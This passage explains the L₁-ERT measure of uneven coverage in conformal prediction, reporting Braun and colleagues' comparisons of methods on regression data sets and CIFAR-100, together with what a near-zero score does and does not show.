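Braun and colleagues then applied the measure to 13 methods on 12 regression data sets with a 90 percent target. Methods designed for even coverage generally had the lowest scores. The table gives L₁-ERT in percentage points, followed by average interval length, for three familiar methods on the six data sets with a single numerical label:

| Data set | Absolute errors | Errors divided by estimated noise | Conformalized quantile regression |
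|---|---|---|---|
| ailerons | 4.6; 1.39 | 1.8; 1.35 | 5.0; 1.50 |
| bank8FM | 9.8; 0.81 | 1.4; 0.91 | 5.3; 0.80 |
| cpu_act | 9.6; 1.14 | 3.7; 1.13 | 5.6; 1.07 |
| house_8L | 5.8; 1.63 | 2.2; 1.62 | 5.3; 1.64 |
| miami | 8.4; 0.98 | 3.3; 0.87 | 6.6; 0.89 |
| sulfur | 5.3; 1.49 | 4.7; 1.43 | 4.7; 1.36 |

Braun and colleagues conclude that more even coverage often comes with larger prediction sets. C-PCP, which builds its sets from simulated labels, had some of the most even coverage and some of the largest sets. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since dividing errors by estimated noise lowered the score in the table on all six data sets and shortened the intervals on five of them.

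Prediction intervals based on absolute errors can have uneven coverage across objects, even when the sample is large and the noise is the same for every object. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) illustrates this with a straight line fitted to data that follow a sine curve. Coverage at some objects stays far from the target because the line is wrong by different amounts at different objects.

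### What a score near zero leaves open

A high score is strong evidence of uneven coverage. With 1,500 test examples and a 90 percent target, the score has a standard error of about 0.008, so a score of 0.091 is more than ten standard errors above zero. A score near zero is much weaker evidence of even coverage, because the classifier may have failed to find a pattern in the misses. If misses depend on the last digits of a patient's weight, every practical classifier will score about zero, even though 5 percent of patients have no coverage.

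Coverage can be poor in small groups even when the true average distance from the target is one percentage point. If average coverage is on target, half of that distance comes from objects with too little coverage. By Markov's inequality, up to 2.5 percent of patients could have coverage 20 points below the target.

Measures that penalise large deviations more heavily can therefore rank methods differently. Braun and colleagues compared two common ways of building prediction sets from a classifier's probabilities on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. The method that keeps the most probable labels had the better L₁-ERT (0.007 against 0.041) but the worse score on a version of the measure based on logarithms (0.409 against 0.191). They attribute the reversal to that method's larger number of empty prediction sets, which give the images concerned no coverage.
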